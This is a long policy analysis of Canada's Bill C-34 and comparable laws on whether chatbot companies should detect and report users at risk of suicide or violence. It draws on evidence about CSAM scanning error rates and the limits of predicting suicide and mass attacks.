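Canada's justice minister must publish an assessment of how each government bill affects rights under the Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The assessment for C-34, tabled on 19 October, is the Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026). It lists freedom of expression and the section 8 protection against unreasonable search and seizure among the rights the bill engages. A law that authorises a search must intrude on privacy no more than is reasonably necessary. The department adds that these assessments are not legal opinions on whether a bill is constitutional.

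Section 8 protects people against the state. When OpenAI searches its own logs and chooses to call the police, it can argue that the state did not conduct a search. That argument is harder to make if the law compels the search or the report. Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, raised this in February when she asked BetaKit how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state". Recommending that companies notify police, rather than requiring it, may therefore help the government defend the bill in court, whatever its reasons for that wording.

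The bill is still in the House of Commons. MPs debated its principles in October, and *'Waiting too long'* (Griffin, 2026) reported that young people were among those asking for a stronger law at the time. The heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November. On 5 December it had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The Liberals have a majority, so Marc Miller, the culture minister, can decide which amendments succeed.

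Miller cited Tumbler Ridge before the committee as an example of the real consequences of online hate. The demand for legislation arose from the case's link to a chatbot, but Parliament has mostly argued over the definition of hate speech and a ban on social media accounts for under-16s, which would not cover chatbots.

If the bill passes in 2027, the police guidelines are also unlikely to be ready before 2028. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) quotes a Conservative MP who cited the government's estimate that the Commission would need 12 to 18 months or more to be ready. Until the guidelines exist, companies will follow their own rules, as OpenAI did in June 2025.

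### American and British rules

Two American states passed laws on "companion" chatbots before Tumbler Ridge. New York's took effect on 5 November 2025. Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and must refer that user to a crisis service. The chatbot must also regularly remind users that they are not talking to a human. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

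California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol that keeps the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and refers users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many referrals they made, without any information that identifies users. Anyone harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Neither state requires operators to tell the police or a parent.

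Some bills in Congress go further. The CHAT Act, as Senator Jon Husted introduced it in September 2025, would require companies to monitor conversations with companion chatbots for suicidal ideation. Minors would need an account linked to a parent's, and the company would have to alert the parent immediately if it detected any. This comes closest to what Adam Raine reportedly wanted, which was for someone at home to find out. It would also explicitly mandate surveillance of communications, and the alert would go even to a parent who is contributing to the child's distress.

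The GUARD Act, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the following month, would instead bar minors from AI companions. Companies would have to check the age of every user, including adults, but they could comply without reading anybody's conversations for signs of danger.

| | Look for danger | Respond to the user | Tell a parent | Tell the police | Publish or report figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
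| Canada, Bill C-34 | As far as the crisis response requires | Yes, interrupt and direct to human help | No | Guidelines on when a company "should" | Yes, including police notifications |
| New York | Yes, with reasonable efforts | Yes, refer to a crisis service | No | No | No |
| California, SB 243 | As far as the crisis response requires | Yes, refer to a crisis service | No | No | Yes, a yearly count of crisis referrals |
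| CHAT Act, as introduced | Yes | Yes, give crisis contacts | Yes, for minors | No | No |
| GUARD Act, as introduced | No | Only to disclose that it is a machine | No | No | No |

The Fourth Amendment gives American lawmakers a reason to be careful about requiring companies to search chatbot logs. It restricts searches by the government, and courts generally admit evidence that a company found voluntarily. If the law required the search, the company might count as the government's agent, and a defendant could ask the judge to exclude the evidence. The federal law on CSAM avoids this problem because it requires companies to report the material they find but not to look for it. The problem matters less for a crisis banner, because nobody intends to use it in a prosecution.

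In Britain, the Online Safety Act already covered some chatbots, such as those that let users share characters or content with one another. In February 2026 the government announced it would bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content. Those duties concern what people may encounter on a service, such as encouragement to suicide, so they mainly affect a chatbot's replies. The Act also requires some companies to report child sexual exploitation and abuse to the National Crime Agency, but it does not require them to report threats of violence or suicidal messages.

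### The comparison with a therapist

Advocates of mandatory reporting often compare a chatbot with a therapist, since people confide in both. The leading case on a therapist's duty to protect others is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969 a student, Prosenjit Poddar, told a psychologist at the university that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. He told the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar and released him when he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned her or her family, and two months later Poddar killed her. In 1976 the Supreme Court of California held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

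The principle supports some duty on companies. A confidential relationship doesn't entitle the listener to ignore a threat to somebody's life, and OpenAI's reviewers had a record of violent conversations. But in *Tarasoff* the professional did tell the police and the killing still happened, so the case gives less support to the view that a report would have been enough.

A therapist has met the patient, can ask further questions, is trained to judge the answers, and learns of a threat without searching for one. A chatbot company learns of a threat only because its software examines what huge numbers of people type. If the law copied *Tarasoff* and held companies responsible for what they "should" have determined, they could hardly avoid liability without searching everyone's conversations. A duty limited to what reviewers had actually read would avoid that pressure to search.

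Canadian law allows professionals to disclose confidences in narrower circumstances than the wording of C-34 would cover. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada allowed a psychiatrist to disclose a privileged confession because it revealed a clear and imminent risk of death or serious injury to an identifiable group. The guidelines in C-34 could recommend a report to the police on suspicion of a risk of death or serious injury, even without an identifiable group or an imminent danger. It would be odd to protect what people tell a psychiatrist more than the same words typed to a chatbot, unless Parliament decides that people should expect less privacy from a chatbot.

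The comparison is weaker still for suicide. Therapists must take reasonable care of a suicidal patient and may in some circumstances break confidentiality, but they are not always required to. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeal court declined to extend *Tarasoff* into a duty to warn the parents of a patient who later killed herself. OpenAI's original policy made roughly the same division, referring threats against other people while keeping self-harm private. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) said that a human therapist would have had to report a suicidal woman whom ChatGPT did not report, which is too strong as a general rule.

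Lawmakers are also trying to stop chatbots from acting as therapists. Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025, and C-34 would require companies to reduce the risk that a chatbot poses as a licensed professional and gives advice on that basis. The bill still defines chatbots partly by their ability to simulate a relationship resembling "therapeutic support". Lawmakers can reasonably forbid chatbots from posing as therapists and regulate the dependence this creates, but they can't then assume that the company has a therapist's skill in judging danger.

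### Email, and a product that talks back

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that Canadians would be reluctant to have Google actively monitor their emails and report on them, and that he sees no significant difference with a chatbot. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) adds that a reporting duty would presumably also reach text messages and documents stored online, since some company handles almost everything people write. He accepts rules on what a chatbot may tell users, but distinguishes them from compulsory monitoring of what users tell it.

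The comparison needs one correction, because Google already scans messages for CSAM, and European governments have fought to let it continue. But governments have not generally asked Google to read ordinary emails, judge whether the writers might become violent, and tell the police. That is the relevant comparison for chatbot conversations, and Geist's point holds for it. A person who emails a friend about a violent fantasy may have the same intentions and the same need for privacy as a person who types it into ChatGPT.

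C-34 nevertheless covers private conversations with chatbots but not private messages between people. The best justification is that a chatbot is a product that replies, so the company selling it is responsible for how it responds when somebody says they want to die. Gmail delivers a suicidal message to its recipient without replying, whereas ChatGPT composes an answer, and according to the Raines' complaint it urged their son to keep his thoughts secret. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed the Setzer family's claims against Character.AI to proceed, treating the app as a product insofar as the claims concerned defects in its design.

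The product argument is a good reason to require software that recognises danger, because a chatbot can't respond safely to something it hasn't recognised. It does not by itself justify telling anyone outside the conversation, since a company can make ChatGPT stop encouraging secrecy, or refuse to discuss weapons, without sending a report to the police. It therefore supports New York's and California's laws, and section 51 of the Canadian bill, much better than it supports the proposed guidelines on notifying the RCMP.

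Seven Tumbler Ridge families take the argument further in their lawsuits, according to the AI Incident Database. They describe ChatGPT as so dangerous that OpenAI routinely identifies users as threats to human life. They also allege that the company refused to call the police because doing so would set a precedent for every later case in which its staff found someone planning violence. If so, OpenAI avoided a safety obligation because meeting it consistently would have been expensive. OpenAI disputes the families' account of its decision.

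The case for reporting a user is stronger if the company discovers that its chatbot gave them tactical advice for an attack. The company has then contributed to a danger that a ban won't remove, since the user keeps the advice. It has less responsibility for a user who only described violent thoughts and received a safe answer. C-34 doesn't make this distinction. Its guidelines on notifying the police would depend on what the user might do, regardless of how the chatbot replied.

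## Does scanning messages catch abusers and protect children?

The laws on chatbot logs are too new to judge by their results. Scanning private messages for CSAM has a much longer record. It has helped police find offenders they would probably have missed and helped children get away from their abusers. But there is no reliable count of either, because most governments don't track which investigations began with a company's report.

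### What the companies find, and how often they are wrong

The Interim Regulation requires companies that scan under it to publish yearly figures. Five did so for 2024, and the European Commission compiled their figures in its November 2025 review.

| | Found in the EU, 2024 | Error figure | What the error figure counts | Appeals, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1.5 million files | 0.12% | Decisions reversed, as a share of all files acted on | About 76,900 files appealed, 1,800 restored |
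| Google | 1,824 files | 0.54% | Hash matches that human reviewers did not confirm | 216 appeals, 19 accounts restored |
| Yubo | 4,484 cases | 13% | Flags for new material or grooming on which moderators took no action | 31 appeals, none successful |
| Microsoft | Over 5,800 files | None | Microsoft said it had too little data | None |
| LinkedIn | 1 image | 0% | Account decisions reversed on appeal | 1 appeal |

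Meta accounts for nearly all of the material. It found 3.6 million files in 2023, and the number fell after it decided to encrypt Messenger by default.

The three main error figures measure different things, so the hundredfold gap between Meta's and Yubo's doesn't show that Meta's tools are better. Google counted the hash matches that its own staff rejected, 10 out of 1,834, and left out mistakes by the classifiers it uses to look for new images. Yubo's 13 per cent, down from 20 per cent in 2023, covers only the harder tasks of finding new images and grooming.

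Meta counted only the decisions it reversed as errors, so any user who didn't get a decision overturned counts as correctly flagged. Guilty users have good reason not to appeal, but innocent users may not appeal either, because they don't understand what happened or would rather open a new account than argue with a company about child abuse. Of the files that users contested, Meta restored about 2.3 per cent in 2024 and 4.6 per cent in 2023.

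A company's error rate can vary greatly with the method used to calculate it. Google restored 19 accounts in a year when it reported 503 to NCMEC, so counting reversed decisions might put its error rate nearer 4 per cent than half a per cent. The Commission declined to draw conclusions from the appeals because the companies hadn't explained what the reviews covered or why they had reversed decisions. None of the companies' error figures measures how much abuse their tools missed.

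### Why a small error rate can mean millions of false alarms

Microsoft searched 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified about 26,000 as CSAM, roughly one in 370,000. Suppose those 26,000 were all the abuse material there was, and that Microsoft had used a classifier with a recall of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, meaning that it wrongly flags one harmless item in a thousand.

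- Of the 26,000 abuse items, it would flag 23,400 and miss 2,600.
- Of the roughly 9.6 billion harmless items, it would flag 9.6 million.
- Its precision would be 23,400 divided by about 9.62 million, or 0.24 per cent. Reviewers would find one true case in every 411 flags.

If each flag took a minute to check, checking them all would take about 160,000 hours, or a year's work for about 90 people. Most of what they looked at would be other people's legal pictures, probably the more intimate ones, since a classifier is most likely to mistake those for abuse.

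The same arithmetic applies to Thorn's claim, repeated by the Commission, that its classifier can be set to 99 per cent precision. The Commission takes this to mean a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, but the two figures match only at a particular base rate. If recall is 90 per cent, about one item in ten must be abuse material. That share is plausible for a test collection but far higher than in people's private messages, so precision measured on the test collection can't be carried over to a messaging service.

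Defenders of classifiers can fairly reply that Microsoft's 26,000 includes only what it found, so the true amount must be higher. Even if it were ten times higher, though, precision would be only about 2.4 per cent. They can also point out that a company can set a much stricter threshold. With one false alarm per million harmless items and a recall of 50 per cent, the same search would produce about 9,600 false flags and 13,000 true ones, but would miss half the abuse. Or the company can run the classifier only where other signs already suggest a problem, which raises the base rate.

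A classifier's flags can be mostly right. Moderators at Yubo, an app for young people, confirmed 87 of every 100 flags for grooming, but groomers are presumably much more common there than in ordinary email. So the objection is strongest against searching everyone's messages for new images or grooming, which at least nine EU governments want the permanent law to allow.

The objection has little force against hash matching. Hany Farid, who helped to develop PhotoDNA, estimated in testimony to the US Congress in 2019 that the program wrongly matches no more than one image in 50 billion, a figure the Commission cites. At that rate, Microsoft's 9.6 billion items would produce a false match about once in five years. Google's 10 rejected matches show that the rate in practice is higher, probably because of wrong entries in the lists or pictures whose meaning is debatable, rather than chance resemblance.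 Even so, reviewers confirmed more than 99 per cent of the matches.

But hash matching mostly finds images of past abuse. Romania told the Commission that police had identified no Romanian victims from the reports, explaining that most of the material was already known internationally. Finding another copy still matters to the person in the picture and identifies someone who trades in such pictures, but it seldom leads directly to a child whom nobody has yet found.

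Reports of grooming are more urgent because the child may still be in contact with the offender. NCMEC's grooming reports concerning the EU rose from 7,691 in 2022 to 106,069 in 2024, probably in part because an American law of May 2024 made such reports compulsory. Of the 158,503 reports France received from NCMEC in 2024, 28,737 concerned the corruption of minors or sexual extortion for money. The most accurate tool is therefore the least likely to find a child in present danger, which strengthens the case for using a less accurate one. However, a groomed child, unlike people who swap pictures, can report the abuse if she isn't too frightened or ashamed.

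### What German police do with the reports

Germany publishes the most useful figures on what happens after a company reports somebody. NCMEC sends its German reports to the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA), which looks for leads and passes them to state police forces. In 2024 the BKA received 205,728 reports, of which 106,353 were criminally relevant under German law, according to *Sexueller Missbrauch von Kindern* (2025), a release from the interior ministry (Bundesministerium des Innern). In 2023 it received about 180,300 reports, of which 89,336 were criminally relevant.

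Nearly 100,000 reports in 2024, more than 270 a day, concerned nothing that German police could treat as a crime. The Left Party MP Donata Vogtschmidt calls these false reports. That doesn't quite describe the technology, because a report can correctly identify a picture that is illegal in the United States but legal in Germany. The difference may matter little to the person whose private message reached the police. A company's error rate, measured by its own reviewers, can't show how often it reports material that is legal in Germany.

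Criminal cases did not rise with the number of reports. Criminally relevant reports grew by 19 per cent from 2023 to 2024, while recorded cases involving abuse images of children or adolescents fell from 54,042 to 52,455. Several reports may concern one suspect, and some of the increase may have appeared later because the police count a case only when they hand it to prosecutors. The 2025 count was 53,192, still below the 2023 level, according to UBSKM's *Sexualisierte Gewalt gegen Kinder und Jugendliche* (2026), a fact sheet from Germany's independent commissioner on child sexual abuse.

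In the 2025 figures, 7,481 of the 34,819 people suspected of offences involving abuse images of children were themselves children and 7,680 were adolescents, together about 44 per cent. The UBSKM explains that these young suspects often filmed themselves or thoughtlessly shared pictures among friends. Germany can't prosecute anyone under 14. The police can still protect a child by finding out that her picture is circulating, but many of the suspects are very different from the predators whom ministers describe.

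Police say that many of these cases began with scanning, though not all did. The BDK (2026), a German detectives' union, says that a considerable share of abuse-image investigations start with material that companies detect automatically, mostly in messages, email and cloud storage. It wants the law to secure hash matching as a minimum but rejects compulsory "chat control". This is the most persuasive police position because the union asks only for the tool with the best evidence. The union is less convincing when it praises the American system for catching offenders without monitoring everybody, because that system's tips exist only because American companies choose to search their users' files.

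According to heise's *Sexual abuse*, the BKA's president, Holger Münch, has said that 75 per cent of leads identify a suspect, which is a good rate for any investigative method. It is harder to learn what happens to those suspects. In October 2025 the government told members of parliament that it had no information on how many abuse-image proceedings prosecutors had dropped since a reform the previous year (Bundesregierung, *Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder*, 2025). Almost a year later, members of the far-right AfD asked how many of the 106,353 relevant reports had led to an investigation, a search, a charge or a conviction (Rupp, Jünger and colleagues, *Effiziente Strafverfolgung im digitalen Raum*, 2026).

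The BKA and German complaint hotlines logged 49,231 reports of abuse material on the internet in 2025, up from 31,536, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *49.231 Hinweise auf kinderpornografische Inhalte in 2025* (2026). These reports are easy to confuse with the NCMEC reports but are counted separately, and the increase does not show how much companies detect in private messages.

### How many children, and how many convictions

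The Interim Regulation also requires governments to report how many children they identified through scanning and how many offenders they convicted. The Commission's table of children adds up to 22,473 for 2024, but 19,344 of them come from Germany. That number is exactly the sum of the 18,085 children and 1,259 adolescents whom German police recorded as victims of sexual abuse that year, whether or not the internet was involved, so the total does not show how many children scanning saved. The German count rose to 20,051 in 2025, according to The Standard's *AI playing a growing role in child sexual abuse, German report warns* (2026).

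Without Germany, the count for 2024 is 3,129 children, and this number is also unreliable. Finland accounts for 1,045 of them and France for 60. Cyprus included every child in its sexual exploitation cases, and Belgium, Portugal, Romania and Spain gave no figure. The Commission acknowledges these problems and says that nobody can calculate an EU total from the data.

Austria is one of the few countries with figures that answer this question. It identified 6 children from NCMEC reports in 2022, 13 in 2023 and 6 in 2024. Over those three years it received about 44,300 reports, or roughly 1,800 for each child identified. According to an answer from the Austrian interior ministry, published by the Austrian Parliament (2026), the reports arrive in two broad groups and the ministry keeps no statistics by offence, so it can't say which kind of report led to those children.

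Only Estonia and Sweden confirmed that the convictions they counted arose from NCMEC reports. Estonia had 18 in three years. Sweden had 232 and received about 63,200 reports, or roughly one conviction for every 270 reports. This ratio understates the yield, because one offender can generate many reports and the courts had not finished with the later cases. That delay must partly explain why Sweden's annual figure fell from 123 to 14 over the period. Germany had 1,779 convictions in 2023 and France had 1,223, but the Commission could not establish a clear link between those convictions and companies' reports.

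These ratios don't settle whether scanning is worthwhile. A company produces a report at almost no cost, and the police might otherwise never have found the 25 Austrian children. Some individual cases are very strong evidence for scanning. In 2014 Google's software detected abuse images in the Gmail account of a Houston man who had an earlier conviction for sexually assaulting a child, and its report led to his arrest. Swedish police described to the Commission a case that began when Canada passed on information about a user of the messaging app Kik, who turned out to have been abusing his partner's children for years.

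The Swedish case bears on the objection that scanners miss most abuse. The UBSKM estimates that about a quarter of abuse happens within the closest family and about half among neighbours, acquaintances and others the child knows. Most abuse never passes through a messaging service. But an abuser who also trades pictures may give himself away by doing so. Michael Seto and colleagues pooled earlier studies in 2011 and found that about one in eight men caught for online sexual offences, most of them involving abuse images, had an official record of abusing a child or adult in person. In the six studies that relied on the men's own accounts, just over half admitted to such abuse. Those men were mostly in treatment or custody and may not be typical, but the link is strong enough that the police can't treat possession of images as a minor matter.

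Britain's National Crime Agency has claimed larger results, with about 800 arrests and 1,200 children safeguarded a month across British policing. Those numbers cover all online child abuse investigations, whatever prompted them, and "safeguarded" can include a child who lives with a suspect but has not been abused.

The Commission had to judge from this material whether the Interim Regulation is proportionate, meaning that its benefits justify the intrusion. It wrote that the available data were "insufficient to provide a definitive answer", but also that "there are no indications that the derogation is not proportionate". With so little data, it could have found no such indications even if the regulation were disproportionate. The companies had also given it no information on whether they scanned in the least intrusive way, or whether they had assessed the effects on privacy beforehand,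 as data protection law requires.

The Commission still concluded that voluntary reporting appears to contribute significantly to protecting a large number of children, and it rejected any test based on the number rescued, given how much abuse damages a child. It is reasonable to refuse to put a monetary value on a child, but governments should still find out whether scanning rescues more children than the same money and police time would rescue in other ways. The Commission is also not a neutral judge, because it proposed this law and wants a permanent one to replace it.

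### What the lapse of 2026 tested

From 3 April 2026 until a new version took effect in July, companies lacked the Interim Regulation's permission to scan because Parliament had refused to renew it. Two days before the lapse, the BKA warned of a "drastic" fall in reports. The BDK predicted that reports would soon come mainly from users and from publicly accessible content. Supporters and opponents of the law could test these predictions against what happened during the lapse.

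The expected fall in reports did not happen. Meister (2026), in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, reported on 25 June that the BKA was still receiving over 10,000 reports a month. He also gives a figure of more than 500 a day, or at least 15,000 a month. The 2024 average was about 17,000 a month. The BKA acknowledged a slight decline but said that its numbers regularly fluctuate and that it could not yet establish a concrete connection with the lapse. About half the reports were criminally relevant, much as before.

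Meister concludes that scanning doesn't need an EU law. Vogtschmidt, who had asked the government for the monthly numbers, said they refuted warnings that police would be flying blind. They certainly refute the BKA's forecast, but they don't show what would happen if scanning stopped, because the largest companies kept scanning on other legal grounds, such as the Digital Services Act or their own terms of service.

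In the gap that began in December 2020, by contrast, Facebook did stop scanning, and reports concerning the EU fell by more than half. The two episodes suggest that the number of reports depends on what a few American companies decide, and that the permission matters only if it affects their decisions. It may have affected the decisions of smaller providers, but their absence would hardly show in the German totals.

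The lapse was also short. Some reports that arrived in April probably concerned messages that companies had searched in March, and encryption was already reducing the number of reports. Even a large fall would not have settled whether scanning protects children, because nobody could have said how many of the missing reports would have led investigators to a child.

### Whether the police can use what they get

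More reports help only if somebody can investigate them. In Denmark, reports rose from 7,556 in 2022 to 10,918 in 2024, while the number of cases police opened fell from 2,474 to 2,097. In 2023, Swedish police ran a national operation to deal with NCMEC reports they had not prioritized, some dating from 2018.

In other countries, it is unclear whether the police see the reports. NCMEC counted 108,800 reports concerning Poland in 2023, but Poland told the Commission it had received 117. For Italy in 2024, NCMEC counted 75,274 and Italy said it had received 9,001. The Commission blames poor record-keeping, which is the most likely explanation for gaps this large. Poor records also mean that nobody outside the Polish police can tell what happened to the other reports concerning Poland.

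The best study of the US part of the system is a 2024 one by the Stanford Internet Observatory, based on interviews with 66 people from police forces, companies, NCMEC and other organisations. It found that officers struggled to tell which reports mattered, because two could look almost identical even though one would lead to a man abusing his own child and the other would lead nowhere. Many companies sent reports with too little information to act on, or didn't say whether an employee had looked at the file.

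Police can't recognise the unpromising half of their reports in advance, which weakens the idea that they could safely discard it. It also means that a large number of classifier flags would bury reports about children in danger under false alarms. Münch has complained that automated reports overwhelm his officers and that only some are usable, according to heise. Extra investigators and better-written reports would help police handle the present volume whatever the EU decides about scanning.

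### People whom companies wrongly report

According to the *New York Times*, Google reported Mark, a San Francisco father, over a photo for his son's doctor. Google's classifier flagged the photo in his photo storage, not in his messages, and a human reviewer agreed. Google later said that its reviewers had not noticed any rash or redness. The new Interim Regulation requires human review for suspected new images, but human review did not prevent this mistake because the reviewer didn't know about the doctor's appointment.

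Police obtained a warrant for Mark's searches, location history, messages, documents and pictures. The investigator decided that no crime had occurred but could not reach Mark to tell him, because Google had closed his account and cut off his email and phone number. The newspaper found a second father, in Texas, with a very similar story.

Two fathers' cases can't show how common such mistakes are. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties obtained better evidence in 2022, when Irish police gave it figures for the 4,192 reports they had received from NCMEC in 2020. Police confirmed 852 as abuse material and could act on 409. Another 471, about 11 per cent, turned out not to be abuse material, and police had kept the data of the people concerned. One year in one small country may not be typical, and companies' tools have changed since. But 11 per cent is far above any error rate that the large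 companies publish for hash matching, and it counts mistakes that no check caught before the reports reached Ireland.

Authorities make the same kind of error. *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (Meister, 2026) describes how the BKA accused a hosting company of spreading abuse material because of two legal YouTube videos, one of them apparently a 1988 documentary about the film composer Hans Zimmer. The BKA admitted the mistake after journalists asked about it. The company had lawyers and a reporter on the case, but most individuals can't count on getting a correction.

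Some people are reported correctly and still don't deserve to be treated as offenders. Until June 2024, German law classed possession of abuse images as a serious crime, so prosecutors could not drop even trivial cases on grounds of minor guilt. The German government says the change was meant to help people such as a chat group member whose phone automatically downloads a picture somebody else has posted, or a parent who finds such a picture on a child's phone and forwards it to the school as a warning. A hash match would be accurate in both cases, and the police could not learn from better matching software that the person had done nothing wrong.

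## Could scanning chats prevent suicides or attacks?

Companies that scan chats for suicidal or violent users want to prevent harm that hasn't happened yet, whereas matching software looks for pictures of past abuse. Scanning for prevention works only if the software recognises dangerous talk, somebody can tell which of the users it flags will act, and the response leaves people safer. Software now recognises suicidal talk fairly well, but predictions of who will act are poor, and few researchers have measured whether the responses help.

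### Recognising suicidal talk

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative test on real conversations. The researchers tested a classifier that runs alongside Ash, a mental health chatbot, and looks for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. They drew 20,000 conversations at random and had a separate language model read each one four times. Clinicians then read the conversations that the language model had flagged and the classifier had missed.

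The language model flagged 800 conversations, and the classifier had caught 456 of them. Clinicians confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 80 of the other 344. Even if all 456 were genuine cases, the classifier missed 80 of 536, or about 15 per cent. One user invented a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for how close they were to acting, and the classifier didn't flag messages written only in that code. Ash itself offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80 conversations.

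To check the language model, clinicians read another 600 random conversations without knowing how it had classified them. They found six that involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The model had flagged all six, along with five harmless ones, so its precision was 55 per cent. Six cases are too few to establish its recall, which could be as low as 54 per cent.

Precision would probably fall sharply on a general chatbot. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05 per cent of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, while 1 per cent of the Ash conversations did. The comparison is rough because one figure counts messages and the other counts conversations. But if the model that checked Ash made errors at the same rate on ChatGPT's messages, only about one flag in 18 would be correct. OpenAI says in a footnote that it has to tolerate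 some false positives to get useful recall.

Results also depend on how openly people write. Common Sense Media (2025), an American children's advocacy group, worked with a Stanford laboratory to test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. It found that they had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but still consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions common among young people.

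A system that recognises danger in a chat may still not alert anyone. In *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), an assessment by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, testers posed as teenagers in crisis on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all included explicit disclosures, but no parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that alerts start working only about three hours after the accounts are linked, but some of the test accounts had been linked for longer.

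Testers spent weeks entering prompts on two other accounts, including 792 that psychiatrists had judged serious enough to warrant crisis help. Parents received four alerts, one of them three days after the first crisis-level message. These figures don't show what share of dangerous messages the software detected, because one alert can reasonably cover many messages. OpenAI's software may also have recognised the danger without reaching the threshold for telling a parent. Even so, a parent who relied on these alerts would have been badly misled.

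### Predicting who will act

Someone who labels a chat as suicidal is judging what the user wrote, not whether the user will attempt suicide. Researchers have tried to predict suicide attempts for decades without much success.

*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies with 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or self-harm. Most of the models used health records, insurance claims or national registries to predict who would die by suicide or need hospital treatment for self-harm.

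In studies that followed whole groups of patients, the models flagged 45 per cent of those who died by suicide and 46 per cent of those who were hospitalised for self-harm. Of the patients rated high-risk, 6 per cent died by suicide and 17 per cent were hospitalised for self-harm. The reviewers concluded that such models are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment, and no better than the older questionnaires.

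Some studies in the review reported much better results, with models that identified 82 per cent of cases. These studies compared people known to have harmed themselves with selected people who had not. Spittal and colleagues warn that this design exaggerates accuracy because it makes a rare event look common. They judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias.

Researchers also often report the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random person who harmed themselves above a random person who didn't. Wen, Luo and Wang (2026), in *Can machine learning predict non-suicidal self-injury?*, found a pooled AUC of 0.83 for one family of models. A model with that AUC can still be wrong about most of the people it flags, because so few people in the group harm themselves.

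These models do, however, identify people at higher risk. In a large American study of patients in specialist mental health care, the 5 per cent rated most at risk accounted for 48 per cent of suicides over the next 90 days. A clinic could sensibly give those patients more attention. But only about 0.3 per cent of them died by suicide in that time, so treating each one as about to die would nearly always be wrong.

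None of this research used chatbot logs. A recently typed plan is probably better evidence of risk than a year-old diagnosis, and a company holding months of conversation may see someone's condition worsen in a way that health records don't show. Chat logs could therefore improve prediction, but the improvement would have to be very large. Spittal and colleagues calculated that in the general population, where about one person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, models as good as today's would be right for one in every 1,000 people they flagged. If a flag were five times as informative, it would be right for one in 200.

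### The arithmetic for ChatGPT

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

- 0.15 per cent of 800 million is 1.2 million people in a week.
- The worldwide suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, 72,000 of the 800 million would die by suicide in a year, or about 1,400 in a week.
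- If every one of those 1,400 were among the 1.2 million, fewer than one flagged user in 800 would die that week.

The last step strongly favours scanning because it assumes that everyone who died that week had told ChatGPT about a plan and that the software missed nobody. The other assumptions matter less. With the slightly higher suicide rate that Spittal and colleagues use, the result is about one in 780. ChatGPT had passed a billion weekly users by September 2026, but growth raises flagged users and expected deaths in proportion, so the ratio stays the same if the 0.15 per cent figure does.

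OpenAI calls its share an initial estimate that may change materially. If the true share were half as large, the best possible result would be about one in 430.

Sam Altman estimated that about 1,500 people who talk to ChatGPT die by suicide each week, using the same kind of arithmetic rather than a count of cases.

Supporters of scanning can object that a week is too short, since a flagged person may die by suicide months later. If the same 1.2 million people were flagged every week of the year and accounted for all 72,000 suicides, 6 per cent of them would die within the year. But many people are in crisis for only a few weeks and others replace them, so more people would be flagged over the year and the share who die would be much lower.

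The better objection is that other outcomes besides death are worth preventing. The World Health Organization estimates that there are more than 20 suicide attempts for every death by suicide. On the same generous assumptions, roughly one flagged user in 40 would attempt suicide that week. And somebody who writes about a plan to die is suffering whether or not they go through with it. Offering that person help is worthwhile either way, so whether a flag counts as a false alarm depends partly on what the company does with it.

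### Mass attacks

Far fewer people commit mass attacks than die by suicide, so attacks are even harder to predict. Suppose ten of a billion weekly users were about to commit a mass attack, which is probably an overestimate. Suppose also that software caught all ten and wrongly flagged only one harmless user in 10,000, a much lower error rate than the language model had in the Ash study. It would flag about 100,000 harmless people along with the ten attackers. If reviewers then cleared 99.9 per cent of the harmless people and none of the attackers, they would still report about 100 innocent people to the police.

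Most people would accept 110 referrals if ten of them identified attackers, since one attack can kill many people. But no evidence suggests that reviewers reading chat logs can dismiss 999 of every 1,000 false alarms without also dismissing a future killer.

Experts with much better information do considerably worse. In 2012 Seena Fazel and colleagues pooled studies of the tools that psychiatrists and prisons use to assess the risk of violence, covering almost 25,000 people. About a quarter of them went on to offend, which is a very high base rate, yet only 41 per cent of those judged to be at moderate or high risk of violence committed a violent offence.

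The best reason to hope that scanning could prevent attacks is that attackers often tell someone first. A 2018 FBI study of 63 people who had carried out public shootings found that 56 per cent had revealed their intention to someone else beforehand. An attacker may tell a chatbot before telling a friend. But the FBI studied only attackers, so its figures can't show how many people say the same things and never attack anyone. The evidence from Van Rootselaar's account has the same limitation, because OpenAI hasn't published what became of the other users its reviewers considered reporting.

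There may also never be enough cases to measure how well a system predicts mass shootings. Spittal and colleagues could draw on 249,000 cases of suicide or self-harm. For mass shootings, there are a few hundred at most, and very few of those shooters have left chatbot logs.

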